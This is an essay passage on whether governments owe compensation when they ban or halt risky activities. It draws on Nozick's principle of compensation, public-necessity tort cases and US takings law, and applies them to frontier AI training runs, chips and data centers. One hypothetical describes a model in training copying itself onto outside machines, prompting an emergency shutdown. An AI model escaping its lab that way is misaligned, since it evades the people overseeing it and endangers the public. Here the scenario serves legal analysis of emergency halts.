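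A court should also be careful about reducing a lab's compensation because of what it has published. Otherwise a lab that found a danger and kept quiet would receive more than a lab that found the same danger and reported it. A lab's knowledge of the risk should count against it whether or not it told the public.

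## Nozick's case for compensating those forbidden to take risks

The rule that the source of a danger gets no compensation fits a dog that is biting a child better than a training run that might never hurt anyone. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that others may forbid an act that only might cause harm, but that those who gain security from the ban must compensate the people it restricts for any disadvantage it causes them. He called this requirement the *principle of compensation*.

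Nozick needed the principle for an argument against anarchists. He imagined people without a government, most of whom hire one large agency to protect their rights, while a few prefer to catch and punish wrongdoers themselves. The agency may stop the few from using methods that are likely to punish innocent people. But this leaves them unable to defend themselves against the agency's clients, so the clients have to provide them with protection, at a discount if they cannot afford the price. An agency that controls the use of force and protects nearly everyone is a small state, and Nozick claimed that such a state could arise without violating anyone's rights.

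### Why people may not take any risk and pay afterward

A simpler rule would let people take any risk as long as they paid for the harm. Nozick's most original objection is that people would live in fear. Suppose someone slips, breaks an arm and collects $2,000, which fully covers the injury. A neighbor might think this a good bargain. But if a stranger told the neighbor, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I will pay you $2,000", the neighbor would spend the month jumping at noises. Most people who were afraid would never be attacked, so nobody would pay them for their fear. The argument covers only some harms, since few people would be afraid if told that someone might take their car next month and pay for it in full.

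The simpler rule also fails when compensation is impossible. Money cannot compensate the dead, and many people could not afford to pay for a serious injury they caused. This objection seems decisive for catastrophic risks, since a company worth $1 trillion could not pay for a disaster that cost $100 trillion.

Forbidding every risk would be just as bad, because mining and railways also endanger people who never agreed to it. Nozick thought people could forbid a risky act, allow it if whoever does it pays anyone harmed, or allow it if they pay everyone exposed to the risk. He admitted that he could not say how likely harm must be before an act violates someone's rights. His principle of compensation covers what people owe to someone whose act is risky enough for them to forbid.

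### The epileptic driver

Nozick's main example is a ban on driving by people with epilepsy. Any one of them might drive for a lifetime without hitting anyone, but nobody can tell in advance who will be harmless. He asked why the harmless driver should "bear the full burden of our inability" to tell. In a society that depends on cars, someone forbidden to drive has trouble getting to work or seeing friends, so the people the ban makes safer should help pay for taxis.

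People who forbid someone to drive need not pay his whole taxi fare, because he saves the cost of running a car. If taxis cost $7,000 a year and the car would have cost $5,000, they owe $2,000. They may also compensate in kind, for example by running a free bus.

By contrast, Nozick thought no compensation was owed to someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on an unwilling stranger, or to a manufacturer forbidden to use a very efficient but dangerous process near people's homes. He first tried to explain the difference by the type of activity involved. Almost everyone drives, and driving matters in their lives, but it is unusually dangerous when certain people do it. Russian roulette and the dangerous process are not a normal part of most people's lives.

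This test is flawed because its result depends on how one describes the activity. Russian roulette can be described as a way of having fun and the dangerous process as a way of earning a living, and nearly everyone does both. Nozick therefore asked instead whether the ban leaves the person at a disadvantage compared with the normal situation. If the dangerous process were someone's only way to make a living, he thought that person should perhaps receive compensation too.

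The compensation could be large. Nozick considered people whom a government locks up because it predicts they will be dangerous. He thought it might have to make up for their disadvantage by housing them in a fenced area with resort hotels and recreational facilities. He wasn't recommending this, but he condemned any scheme of preventive restraint that did not provide adequate compensation.

Nozick argued that people may have a right to forbid a risky act only if they compensate the person they forbid. This was his answer to the objection that either they have a right to forbid the act and owe nothing, or they have no such right and should leave the person alone. Like Shafer-Landau's similar view of the cabin, Nozick's answer needs a further reason for thinking that the condition exists. His reason is that it is unfair to make one person bear the whole burden of everyone's ignorance.

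### How to measure a disadvantage

Nozick's measure is much less generous than the usual ones. Suppose a lab expects to make $500 million from a training run, and could make $350 million by using the same chips to serve customers. If the run is banned, *full compensation* would be $150 million, the amount that restores the lab to the position it would have been in without the ban. *Market compensation* would be the price the lab could have negotiated for giving up the run. If the public would have paid up to $900 million to avoid the danger, that price could be anywhere from $150 million to $900 million.

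Compensation for disadvantage, unlike either of these, depends on whether the lab is badly placed compared with the normal situation. A lab that makes $350 million obviously is not, so the public owes it nothing.

Nozick ruled out market compensation because the public would get so little for its money. A person who buys bread is better off than if the baker did not exist, but a person who pays a neighbor not to endanger her is only as well off as if the neighbor had never existed, so the two have no gain from trade to divide. For the same reason, Nozick did not think people must bargain with someone before banning a dangerous activity. On this point he is harder on labs than Thomson, who thought people should seek a release first when they can.

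Nozick also explained why the payment is less than the full loss. The person is dangerous enough that others may stop the activity, which is a reason to pay nothing, but might never have harmed anyone, which is a reason to pay in full. Nozick thought that compensation for disadvantage took proper account of both reasons. He denied that it was merely a compromise between two positions, adopted because he could not tell which was right.

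Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, points out that the measure of disadvantage has to be objective. In Nozick's imagined society, some people might love hunting down those who wronged them. They lose something they care about when the agency takes over, but Nozick thinks they are no worse placed than others if they get reliable protection. Similarly, if a lab's founder believes that building a superhuman AI is the purpose of her life, she would personally lose more from a ban but would not be more disadvantaged by it.

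### A firm that trains frontier models

On this view, the case against compensating a frontier lab is very strong. Only a handful of firms train the most capable models, and they do it largely for profit. Nozick considered a manufacturer that must give up its best option but still has other profitable ones, while everyone else may pursue their best options because these happen to be safe. He asked whether the manufacturer is especially disadvantaged and answered, "Clearly not." A lab that can still sell its existing models is in much the same position.

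The case for payment is strongest for a firm with nothing else to sell. If a ban bankrupts a startup that has spent all its money preparing for one large run, the startup's supporters could compare it to the person whose only way to earn a living was the dangerous process.

But Nozick's principle protects people, and the people behind a startup usually have other options. Its researchers can find other jobs, and its investors have probably put most of their money elsewhere. A founder who had invested everything and had few other prospects might have a claim to something like a decent income while she found other work. That might come to $200,000, even if the run had been expected to earn $200 million.

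A government might also ban only some labs because it trusts the others' safety methods more. The banned labs could then compare themselves to the epileptic, who has to stay off the road while other people drive. This makes the ban look more unfair, but it doesn't much change how much compensation is owed. The epileptic has a claim because ordinary life is hard without a car, and being forbidden something that others may do would not be enough to create one.

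### A researcher shut out of ordinary computing

Smaller users of computing power have a better claim. Suppose a professor uses 20 H100 chips to study proteins. MIRI's draft treaty would require her to move them into a monitored facility, because they exceed its limit of 16. If she now pays $40,000 a year to run them and the facility charges $100,000, the taxi rule suggests that the public owes her $60,000 a year or a subsidized place in the facility.

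An opponent of this payment would say that very few people own more than $600,000 worth of chips. A professor limited to a smaller cluster is no worse off than most other professors, so the rule leaves her in the normal situation. This seems right if her work can continue on 16 chips. If it can't, the answer depends on whether we compare her with professors in general or with those in her field, and Nozick doesn't say which comparison to use.

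The claim to compensation is strongest when a rule cuts someone off from computing altogether. Suppose cloud companies must check their customers, and a small accounting firm fails the check because its owner once worked for a suspicious lab. Accounting firms need computers about as much as commuters need cars. If regulators may exclude the firm, the people this makes safer should pay the firm's extra cost of getting its work done another way.

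Nozick might not let the regulators exclude it. He thought it illegitimate to restrain people in advance when the feared harm depends on a wrongful decision they have not yet made. A programmer would have to decide to build a weapon, whereas a driver does not decide to have a seizure. Rabinowitz (1978), in the doctoral thesis *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, takes this principle to rule out gun control laws that apply to ordinary people. If so, someone regulators suspect of bad intentions could demand access and not just money. A lab that might lose control of its model by accident is more like the driver.

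### What counts as normal

The most common complaint about the principle is that nobody knows what the normal situation is. Nozick conceded that he had no theory of disadvantage and was not completely comfortable relying on a principle whose details he had not worked out. What is normal also changes over time. In 1900, a ban on driving would have disadvantaged almost nobody. If training large models ever became as common as driving is now, researchers affected by a ban would have a much stronger claim to compensation.

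Handfield's partial reply is that payment does not need to match each person's own valuation, so an estimate based on typical people is good enough. It is fairly easy, for example, to work out what a typical commuter needs in place of a car. He suggests that an objective standard suits rights whose benefits are easily replaced, such as a right to money, better than rights like freedom of movement, though he admits that this begs the question against people who value the lost activity in an unusual way. The distinction helps with chips, because a firm can rent others, but a scientist forbidden to work on a question has lost something much harder to replace.

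A defender of the principle should also measure disadvantage against the ordinary life open to people before a ban. Otherwise, if every lab had to stop training, one could say that not training had become normal and so the ban disadvantaged no one. Any activity, even an essential one such as using a telephone, could then be banned without compensation as long as the ban applied to everybody. Measured against life before the ban, a universal ban on telephones would disadvantage many people, but a universal ban on frontier training would still disadvantage very few.

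### Rich and poor risk-takers

Rabinowitz argues that the principle treats people unfairly according to their wealth. Suppose a rich man owns a factory that uses a dangerous process, and some very poor people move in nearby. They may force him to close it and pay him nothing, even if he loses a fortune and was there first, because he can easily make a living elsewhere. Now suppose a group of poor people open a factory with the same process to escape poverty. Their neighbors may close it only if they pay enough to lift the group out of its disadvantage. This would be so expensive that the neighbors would probably put up with the danger. Rabinowitz thinks the amount of risk people may impose on others should not depend on how rich they are.

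The objection is serious when a few neighbors have to pay. It matters less when a government bans an activity that might cause a catastrophe, because even a generous payment to a poor laboratory would be small compared with the harm the ban could prevent. The difference in payment is also easier to accept than Rabinowitz suggests, since losing a source of income is worse for a person who has no other.

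His second objection is harder to answer. Suppose one man owns ten factories that together are dangerous enough to ban. He sells them to ten people, each of whom poses too small a risk for anyone to forbid. The neighbors are in as much danger as before, but they can no longer close any of the factories, because Nozick judges each person's acts separately. AI could raise the same problem. If ten labs each had a 0.2 percent chance per year of causing a disaster and a government could ban only risks above 1 percent, it could ban none of them, though together they would create a risk of almost 2 percent. Rabinowitz would solve this with public rules that people judge by their overall results, and democratic procedures for deciding who makes them.

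In *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (1985), the philosopher Peter Railton raised a more general difficulty for theories of natural property rights. If people have a right against every unwanted intrusion, however slight, most of ordinary life is forbidden, because nearly everything people do imposes some pollution or risk on others. If some of these intrusions are allowed, the theory needs a way to decide which, and it is hard to do that without weighing the benefits to some people against the burdens on others. Nozick himself proposed allowing pollution whose benefits exceed its costs, provided those who benefit compensate those who suffer. His proposal does involve weighing, but the compensation keeps it from simply sacrificing the losers. This reply works for airport noise, where the airline can pay the homeowners, but it fails for risks of death on a scale that nobody could pay for.

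### Whether the principle weakens rights

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Eric Mack objects that chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* treats rights as much weaker than the other chapters do. A *property rule*, which usually protects a house, forbids taking something without the owner's consent, while a *liability rule* lets others take it if they pay. Mack thinks chapter 4 protects people's rights only with a liability rule, except where payment is impossible or very difficult to arrange. Yet Nozick later says that the core of a property right is the right to decide what happens to the thing.

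Mack adds that the weaker view would justify more government than Nozick wanted. If a person's right to her money is only a right to fair payment for it, a state could tax her without her consent as long as it gave her police protection worth at least as much, whereas Nozick's minimal state does not tax anyone.

Nozick partly answered this by distinguishing the principle of compensation from ordinary payment for crossing a person's boundary, which would have to restore the person's whole loss. On this reading, the epileptic has no full right to drive dangerously, so the ban doesn't turn a strong right into a weak one. But if the ban infringes no ordinary right, the payment needs some other basis, and Nozick deliberately left open whether one could derive the principle from anything deeper. A lab that relied on Nozick would therefore have to appeal to fairness. It could not also claim the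 larger sum that an infringement of its property right would justify.

Nozick wrote in a footnote that he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether rights may be violated to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". Chapman later used that phrase in summarizing Lomasky's account of the backpacker.

### When the danger proves unfounded

Nozick's compensation for people forbidden to take a risk does not depend on whether they would have caused harm. A driver with epilepsy, for example, gets money for taxis as soon as she is banned from driving. A rival rule would pay nothing at first, then pay in full if the ban turned out to be a mistake.

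The rival rule's apparent fairness depends on what counts as a mistake. Suppose a government bans 100 training runs, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. On average, 99 of them would have been harmless. If banning a harmless run counts as a mistake, the government was mistaken about 99 times, even though each ban was probably wise. It would also owe money to nearly every lab but couldn't tell which one to leave out, because nobody finds out what a banned run would have done.

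Philosophers disagree about how to judge acts whose results nobody could foresee. In Thomson's example, a woman turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbor's death. Thomson held that the woman was permitted to turn on the stove but ought not to have caused the death. Zimmerman, in *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (2006), argues that these claims cannot both be true and rejects the second. The same reasoning suggests that officials who stopped a run on good evidence did nothing wrong, even if the model would have been harmless. They might still owe the lab something, as the backpacker owes the cabin's owner.

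A danger can prove unfounded in two ways. One driver has epilepsy and is a risk to others, but by luck would never have had a seizure at the wheel. Another never had epilepsy and was no more dangerous than anyone else, but her doctor misread a test. It seems reasonable to pay the second driver for everything she lost, much as Holmes thought the owner of the healthy horse deserved payment after officials killed it.

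Nozick made a similar distinction in chapter 5, where the protective agency delays someone who wants to punish one of its clients. If the agency doesn't know whether the person's method of establishing guilt is reliable, it may delay the person while it investigates. If the method turns out to be reliable, the agency owes full compensation for the delay. Otherwise it owes compensation only for any disadvantage.

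The rule applies well to a lab whose safety methods nobody has examined. Suppose a government halts the lab's run for three months while assessors test its methods, and the lab loses $60 million. If it could have recovered $20 million by renting out its idle chips, Nozick would count only the other $40 million, because he thought compensation should cover the losses that remain after reasonable steps to limit them. If the tests show that the methods are reliable, the government owes the $40 million. If they show a real danger, it probably owes nothing, even if this particular run would have gone well. Nozick asked who has to prove reliability but did not answer. Placing the burden on the lab seems sensible, since it knows its methods best, provided the government gives it a fair chance to take the test.

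This rule suits a short pause for testing but not a ban that lasts for decades, because the proof might come long after the lab had closed. The lab could sell its claim in the meantime. Nozick suggested that people who face a risk of death could similarly sell the right to a payment that would otherwise go to their estates. If a lab had a 25 percent chance of receiving $40 million, its claim would be worth at most $10 million today, and less if the buyer had to wait many years. The sale would replace a payment that depends on later proof with a sum fixed beforehand, based on what investors reasonably believed about the danger.

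Large labs could manage under either rule. A person who has lost access to ordinary computing needs money for a substitute right away, just as the driver needs money for taxis. A claim that pays only if scientists eventually change their minds would be little help.

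## Property destroyed to save the public

Nozick would have made the people whom a ban protects pay part of its cost. When someone destroys property in an emergency to save the public, American courts have usually left the whole loss with the owner under the doctrine of public necessity. Critics reply that the public should pay because it received the benefit. If an emergency shutdown caused an AI company large losses, the company would be compensated under the critics' view but not under the courts' doctrine.

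### Flour, fire and oil tanks

During the American Revolution, officials moved 227 barrels of flour to a depot, where the British captured them. The owner asked Pennsylvania for the value of the flour, and the state's Supreme Court refused in *Respublica v. Sparhawk* (1788). According to Higginson's opinion in *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2023), a federal appeals case, the Pennsylvania judges relied on old rules about necessity. A traveler could cross private land if the road was out of repair, and anyone could pull down houses to keep a fire from spreading. The judges also told a story about the Great Fire of London in 1666, in which the Lord Mayor would not order the demolition of forty wooden houses for fear of being liable for trespass, and half the city burned.

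During a great fire in San Francisco, a man named Surocco was carrying goods out of his house when John Geary, the city's chief official, had it blown up to make a firebreak. Surocco sued, claiming that he could have saved more of his possessions. According to *Necessity (tort)*, the California Supreme Court held in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853) that Geary owed nothing. The judges thought the right to destroy property in such an emergency came from natural law and did not depend on any government, and that without it one stubborn owner could cause the loss of a whole city. They added that a person who destroyed property without apparent need would have to pay for it.

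In December 1941, as Japanese troops approached Manila, the US Army destroyed oil companies' terminals there so that the Japanese could not use them. The government later paid the companies for fuel and vehicles that the Army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the US Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing more, because the Fifth Amendment was "no comprehensive promise" to make good every loss caused by war. Justice Douglas dissented, arguing that when the government sacrifices someone's property for the common good, the public should bear the loss.

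### Officials who might hesitate

The classic argument for denying compensation is based on the Lord Mayor of London's failure to have houses pulled down in time during the Great Fire of 1666. Officials who have to pay for what they destroy may wait too long, and if they delay an hour, a fire can destroy far more than a few houses.

But the Lord Mayor was afraid of having to pay for the houses himself, and Surocco sued Geary rather than the city. A government can remove that fear by protecting the official from lawsuits and paying the owner out of taxes. It might still hesitate because of the expense, although the sums are usually small. *Public Benefit Private Burden* (2026), a study of police damage by the Institute for Justice, a nonprofit law firm that represents property owners, concludes that governments often refuse to pay even though they could easily afford to. Reason's *Study* (2026)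 reports that they deny more claims than they approve. The Institute has an obvious interest in its conclusion, but few cities would let a gunman go free to avoid paying for damaged doors and windows.

The argument is stronger for AI, because the sums are larger and the danger may be global. Suppose that letting a training run continue carries a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage around the world, an expected loss of $1 billion. Stopping the run would cost the lab $500 million, so it is worthwhile for the world as a whole. But if only a quarter of the damage would fall on the lab's own country, stopping the run would save that country's citizens an expected $250 million, and their government might be unwilling to pay the lab $500 million in compensation.

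A government that never has to pay could make the opposite mistake. If the chance of disaster were 0.01 percent, the expected damage would be $100 million, so stopping the run at a loss of $500 million to the lab would do more harm than good. An official who did not have to count that loss might stop it anyway. When millions of lives are at risk, this is surely the less serious mistake, but it is a reason to make governments pay at least part of the cost.

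### Property that was already doomed

Surocco's house would probably have burned down even if Geary had not destroyed it. The oil terminals in Manila were about to become useful to Japan. If an owner was going to lose something anyway, whoever destroys it seems to have taken little.

The argument that the house would soon have burned anyway bears only on how much compensation is owed. A house with an hour left to stand is worth very little, so its owner would receive little under an ordinary right to compensation, without any special rule. The argument also does not cover the goods that Surocco could have carried out before the fire arrived. The court answered that waiting would have made it too late to stop the fire. That explains why Geary could not wait, but not why Surocco should bear the loss.

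The government's conduct in Manila does not fit the argument either, because the government paid for fuel that the Japanese would have captured along with the tanks.

### Burdens for the public as a whole

The main authority for making the public pay is *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), which did not involve an emergency. A shipbuilder working for the Navy had not paid its suppliers, so they held liens (legal claims) on the unfinished boats. When the shipbuilder defaulted, the Navy took over the boats, and the suppliers could no longer enforce their liens. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking. Justice Black wrote that the Takings Clause should keep the government from forcing a few people to bear burdens that "in all fairness and justice" belong to the public as a whole.

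The Minnesota Supreme Court, which had long before made a steamship company pay for damaging a dock, applied this idea to the police in *Wegner v. Milwaukee Mutual Insurance Co.* (1991). A suspected felon had barricaded himself in Wegner's house, and the Minneapolis police fired tear gas and concussion grenades into it, causing extensive damage. The lower courts had excused the city because of public necessity. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had to pay Wegner whether or not the police had acted reasonably. The officers themselves owed nothing, so the ruling avoids the Lord Mayor's worry about personal liability.

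The judges went too far in fearing that no court would ever find a taking if public necessity excused the city from paying. A city that wanted Wegner's land for a road would still have to buy it. The judges were also applying Minnesota's constitution, which requires compensation for property that the government destroys or damages for public use, while the Fifth Amendment mentions only property "taken". So *Wegner* is better evidence of what is fair than of what the Fifth Amendment requires.

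The British case closest to *Caltex* initially went the other way. In 1942 British forces destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations near Rangoon to keep them from the advancing Japanese. In *Burmah Oil Co. v. Lord Advocate* (1964), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three votes to two that the government could lawfully destroy the installations but had to pay for them. The majority made an exception for damage done in the fighting itself, such as a house shelled in battle. The exception did not cover the installations because British forces had deliberately sacrificed one company's property.

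The company never collected, because Parliament passed the War Damage Act 1965, which retroactively abolished the right to compensation for lawful destruction by the Crown in wartime. Ministers argued that it would be unfair to pay an oil company in full when so many other people had received much less for their wartime losses. This is a reasonable answer to *Armstrong*, because if almost everyone has suffered, the owner of a demolished refinery is not bearing the public's burden alone. The same argument would be a poor reason for refusing to pay an AI firm, since a successful restriction might cost a few companies billions of dollars and most people nothing.

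An American legislature could not have done what Parliament did if the company's right came from the Takings Clause. Whether the clause has an emergency exception therefore matters to any American lab, and courts have been arguing about that for several years in litigation over a house in Texas.

### Vicki Baker's house

In July 2020, Deanna Cook was getting her mother's house in McKinney, Texas, ready for sale. Her mother, Vicki Baker, had retired to Montana. Wesley Little, a handyman who had once worked at the house, arrived with a 15-year-old girl he had kidnapped. Cook recognized them from a Facebook post. She let them in, said she had to go to the supermarket, and phoned Baker, who called the police.

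Little released the girl but stayed in the attic with several guns and said he would shoot it out. The police launched dozens of tear gas grenades into the house, blew in the front and garage doors with explosives and flattened the back fence with an armored vehicle. Inside, they found that Little had killed himself. The explosions blinded and deafened Baker's dog, and the gas ruined almost everything she had left in the house, including an antique doll collection from her mother.

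Baker's insurer would not pay because home insurance generally excludes damage done by the government, and the city rejected her entire claim. A jury put her losses at $59,656.59. The city had offered her the full amount before the trial, but she declined because it would not promise to treat future owners better.

In October 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, overturned the judgment Baker had won under the Fifth Amendment. The city had asked for a broad rule that nobody can claim compensation for what officials destroy under the police power. The court refused, because the Supreme Court had often found that a use of the police power could also be a taking. It adopted a narrower rule that a government owes nothing for damage that was "objectively necessary" in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people. Baker lost under this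 rule because she had always agreed that the police did what they had to do.

The ruling relied on history. *Sparhawk* came only three years before the ratification of the Fifth Amendment, and later courts had repeated its rule. In 1822 a congressional committee rejected the claim of a Louisiana landowner who had lost $19,250 when American troops cut a levee to keep British cannon from reaching New Orleans. This is good evidence, but some of it concerns a different question. In cases like Surocco's, the court had to decide whether the person who destroyed the house had done a legal wrong. Even if he had not, the public could still owe the owner money. Justice Holmes wondered in 1922 whether the firebreak cases rested "as much upon tradition as upon principle".

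Higginson acknowledged that scholars tend to think the exception wrongs people like Baker, and that Armstrong's principle plainly favored her. But he thought only the Supreme Court could put fairness ahead of its own precedents.

The Supreme Court declined to hear *Baker v. City of McKinney* in November 2024. In a statement, Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Gorsuch, called the question of compensation serious. If McKinney had knocked down Baker's house to build a park, it would certainly have had to pay. The police had also damaged the house for the public's benefit, but Baker alone had to bear the cost. Sotomayor read the older cases as concerning property whose destruction was inevitable, such as the Boston building in *Bowditch* that a fire was about to consume and the Manila terminals that the Japanese were about to capture. The damage to Baker's house was necessary but not inevitable,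 since the police could have waited outside and Little might never have harmed the house. She thought it was still an open question whether the older cases covered such damage.

### Rulings since 2024

Baker eventually won under the Texas Constitution, which also forbids uncompensated takings. The Texas Supreme Court held in *Steele v. City of Houston* (1980) that the police may have to pay for a house they destroy while pursuing criminals. After losing her federal claim, Baker asked the trial judge to enter judgment on the Texas one, and he did so in June 2025. The legal blog Inverse Condemnation (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit affirmed on May 22, 2026, almost six years after the raid. The Institute for Justice's *Appeals Court Upholds Ruling That City Must Compensate Innocent Woman* (2026) puts the award at $60,000 plus interest. The ruling settled only Baker's dispute with McKinney,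 and the Texas Constitution binds the state and its cities but not the federal government. *Steele* also lets a city avoid paying by proving "a great public necessity", such as war or pestilence, so even Texas might not pay a lab that it had shut down to avert a catastrophe.

Carlos Pena did worse in California. In August 2022 a fugitive barricaded himself inside Pena's printing shop in North Hollywood, and a Los Angeles SWAT team wrecked the shop and its equipment. Pena put the damage at about $60,000. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit held in *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025), in an opinion by Bennett, that the city owed him nothing because the destruction was reasonable and necessary. One judge went further in a concurrence quoted by Inverse Condemnation. She reasoned that the police's long-standing privilege to search and arrest limits every property right, so "no property right was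 infringed at all". Specificationists reason the same way about the freezing backpacker. Because her exception concerned arrests, it would not help a government that halted a training run.

In June 2022, police in South Bend, Indiana, searched Amy Hadley's home for a fugitive who had never been there, because they had wrongly concluded that he had used her internet connection. They fired some 30 tear gas canisters into the house and punched holes in the walls, causing at least $16,000 in damage. The Seventh Circuit rejected her claim under the broad rule that the Fifth Circuit had refused to adopt, so the police's mistake made no difference. Under the narrower rule, she could at least have argued that it was not objectively necessary to destroy an innocent person's house to look for someone who wasn't there.

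On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear Pena's case or Hadley's. Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026) reports that Sotomayor, again joined by Gorsuch, repeated that the question was open and wanted lower courts to keep working on it. She complained that few of those courts had explained where a police-power exception comes from. In *Hadley v. City of South Bend* (2026), Hadley's lawyers counted three circuits with a police-power exception, two with a necessity exception, one with an exception for searches and arrests, and two that apply ordinary takings rules.

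A lab halted by the federal government would probably face one of the worst of these rules. Claims against the United States for more than $10,000 normally go to a special court in Washington, with an appeal to the Federal Circuit, one of the three courts with a police-power exception. The Federal Circuit adopted the exception in 2008, when it ruled against a drug wholesaler that had done nothing wrong. Prosecutors had seized the wholesaler's medicines as evidence in a case against someone else and kept them until they expired, and the wholesaler received no compensation.

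### A planned law and an order to halt

Suppose Congress spends a year writing a law that limits training runs. The argument about hesitation would not apply, because nobody would have to weigh the cost of compensation while trying to save a city. Congress could estimate the losses, decide who deserves payment and set aside the money. The Fifth Circuit's exception would not apply either, since a danger that leaves a year for debate is hardly imminent. A lab might still receive no compensation for other reasons, but the government could not justify that by appealing to an emergency.

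Suppose inspectors learn at noon that a model still in training has begun copying itself onto machines outside the lab. They order the training run to stop by evening. They also shut down every large computing cluster nearby, because any of them might hold a copy. One cluster belongs to a university that was using it to simulate the climate. The inspectors have overwhelming reason to act without the owners' permission, and no time to negotiate a price.

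But this doesn't mean the university should never be paid. Officials can shut down the cluster tonight and pay the university next month, as with Bohlen's incomplete privilege.

Governments can set compensation for an urgent order in advance. MIRI's draft treaty would allow its technical body to pause a training run partway through, and the people who write such a rule could fix a price at the same time, knowing that someone may use the rule years later. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, for example, a ten-day shutdown of 100,000 chips would cost $48 million, and a government could promise that rate to any owner who turned out to have no part in the danger. An inspector could then give the order without calculating anything, and chip owners would have less reason to delay or to hide their machines. Baker and her daughter called the police at once, but others might not if they expected to lose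 a house as a result.

The emergency also ends. Assessors might establish within ten days that the university's cluster holds no copy, or that the lab's model can safely go back into training. If the government keeps either one shut down for another year, it needs a different justification for not paying, because it is no longer short of time. The loss from a short halt may be modest, since engineers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one, but erasing those copies would be much more like blowing up a house.

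Private people, as well as officials, can invoke public necessity, as Cohan points out. The cloud company that wiped an uninvolved customer's run to save its own machines would owe the customer for the damage, but if it had done so to save a city, it would traditionally owe nothing. Its generous motive is a reason not to make it pay, but the customer has lost just as much in either case, so someone else could pay.

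### A firm that would have perished too

A government lawyer might argue that the university, or a lab whose own model was safe, has lost nothing. On this argument, if the escaped model would have killed everyone, their clusters would have been worthless the next day, so ten idle days left them better off than they would otherwise have been.

The old fire cases, however, depend on a narrower idea of what would have happened anyway. Suppose the flames in San Francisco are about to reach one house, which will burn whatever Geary does, while another house ten streets away will burn only if nobody stops the fire. If Geary blows up the distant house to make a wider firebreak, its owner loses a house that would have survived if he had destroyed a different one. The owner's neighbors would also have lost everything in an unchecked fire, but their houses are still standing.

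A safe lab is like the distant house, because stopping the dangerous model alone would have saved it. If officials had to stop safe runs too, since they could not tell which runs were dangerous, the safe lab gave up its run for protection that everyone else received without giving up anything. The lawyer's argument would also justify far too much. Anyone's farm or savings would be worthless after human extinction, so a government could seize any of them for a project to prevent extinction and claim that the owners had lost nothing. Armstrong's principle is meant to prevent a government from singling out owners in this way.

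The argument that the property would have been lost anyway works better against the firm whose own run was the danger, since a run certain to end in catastrophe would never have earned anything. But certainty is rare. Suppose a run would earn a firm $500 million if it ended safely, but had a 5 percent chance of destroying everyone, the firm included. The expected profit is then $475 million, so the argument reduces the firm's claim by only a twentieth. For a $400,000 house with a 95 percent chance of burning down, the same calculation leaves $20,000.

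To deny the firm the remaining $475 million, the government has to rely on the danger the run posed to other people, as it could with a dog that was attacking a child, and not on the danger to the firm itself.

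## Takings law applied to training runs, chips and data centers

Congress could not rely on the emergency exception for a law it had spent a year planning, so a firm's claim to payment would depend on ordinary takings law. The firm would first have to show that it owned something the law treats as property. The court would then look for a physical appropriation and, if it found none, for a complete loss of economic use. Owners who prove either usually win, but in all other cases courts weigh three factors and usually rule against the owner.

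### Raisins and union organizers

Chips would pass the first step easily, because the Takings Clause protects movable things as well as land. The leading case is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). To keep raisin prices up, a federal program made California growers hand over part of each crop to a committee, which sold it to exporters or gave it away. Growers received whatever remained of the proceeds. In 2002–03 the committee demanded 47 percent of the crop and paid growers less than the raisins had cost to grow. The next year it demanded 30 percent and paid nothing. Marvin and Laura Horne turned the committee's trucks away, and the government ordered them to pay about $480,000 for the missing raisins and more than $200,000 in penalties.

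The Supreme Court sided with the Hornes. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government has to pay when it takes a car, just as when it takes a home. The government objected that it could have limited raisin sales instead, at the same cost to growers, without owing them anything. Roberts replied that the means matter as well as the result. Whether the government owes compensation therefore depends partly on how it acts, which can look arbitrary, though most people would rather be told not to sell something than have it taken.

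A government can appropriate property by giving outsiders a right to enter it. California used to let union organizers enter farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this was a taking because it deprived farmers of the right to keep people out. Chief Justice Roberts listed exceptions for isolated trespasses, for entries that older law already allowed, such as those in an emergency, and for safety inspections that an owner accepts in return for a license. His examples included inspections of drug factories and nuclear material.

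### Land with no use left

David Lucas paid $975,000 in 1986 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, where he planned to build houses. Two years later the state banned new houses on that stretch of coast, and a trial judge found that the lots had become worthless. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, however good its purpose, unless older principles of property or nuisance law already forbade that use. Justice Scalia's example of the exception was a company that must remove its nuclear plant because the site turns out to lie on an earthquake fault. South Carolina could find no such principle against beach houses, and it ended up buying the lots and then selling them for building.

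The property has to lose all its value. Scalia conceded that an owner who lost 95 percent of it might get nothing, while one who lost all of it would recover in full.

Scalia also made a remark about movable property that matters for chips. States have always had so much control over commerce, he wrote, that owners should know a new rule "might even render" such property "economically worthless", at least if its only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. That qualification excludes a data center's chips, which earn money without being sold. But lower courts have not always kept to it. After South Carolina outlawed video poker machines in 2000, a company that had supplied them to bars and shops asked for compensation. The federal appeals court for that region refused in 2007, partly because the machines were personal property in a heavily regulated trade.

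### The Penn Central factors

Most regulation leaves the owner in possession of something useful. Judges then apply *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the city refused to let a railroad company build an office tower of more than 50 stories on top of Grand Central Terminal, a protected landmark. A developer had promised the company at least $3 million a year for the space. The Supreme Court found no taking, and named three factors that judges should weigh:

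- the rule's economic impact on the owner,
- how far it interferes with expectations on which the owner had based investments,
- the character of the government's action, since a physical invasion looks more like a taking than a program that adjusts benefits and burdens for the common good.

The company could still run the terminal at a reasonable profit, as it had for 65 years, and could transfer some of its unused building rights to other sites.

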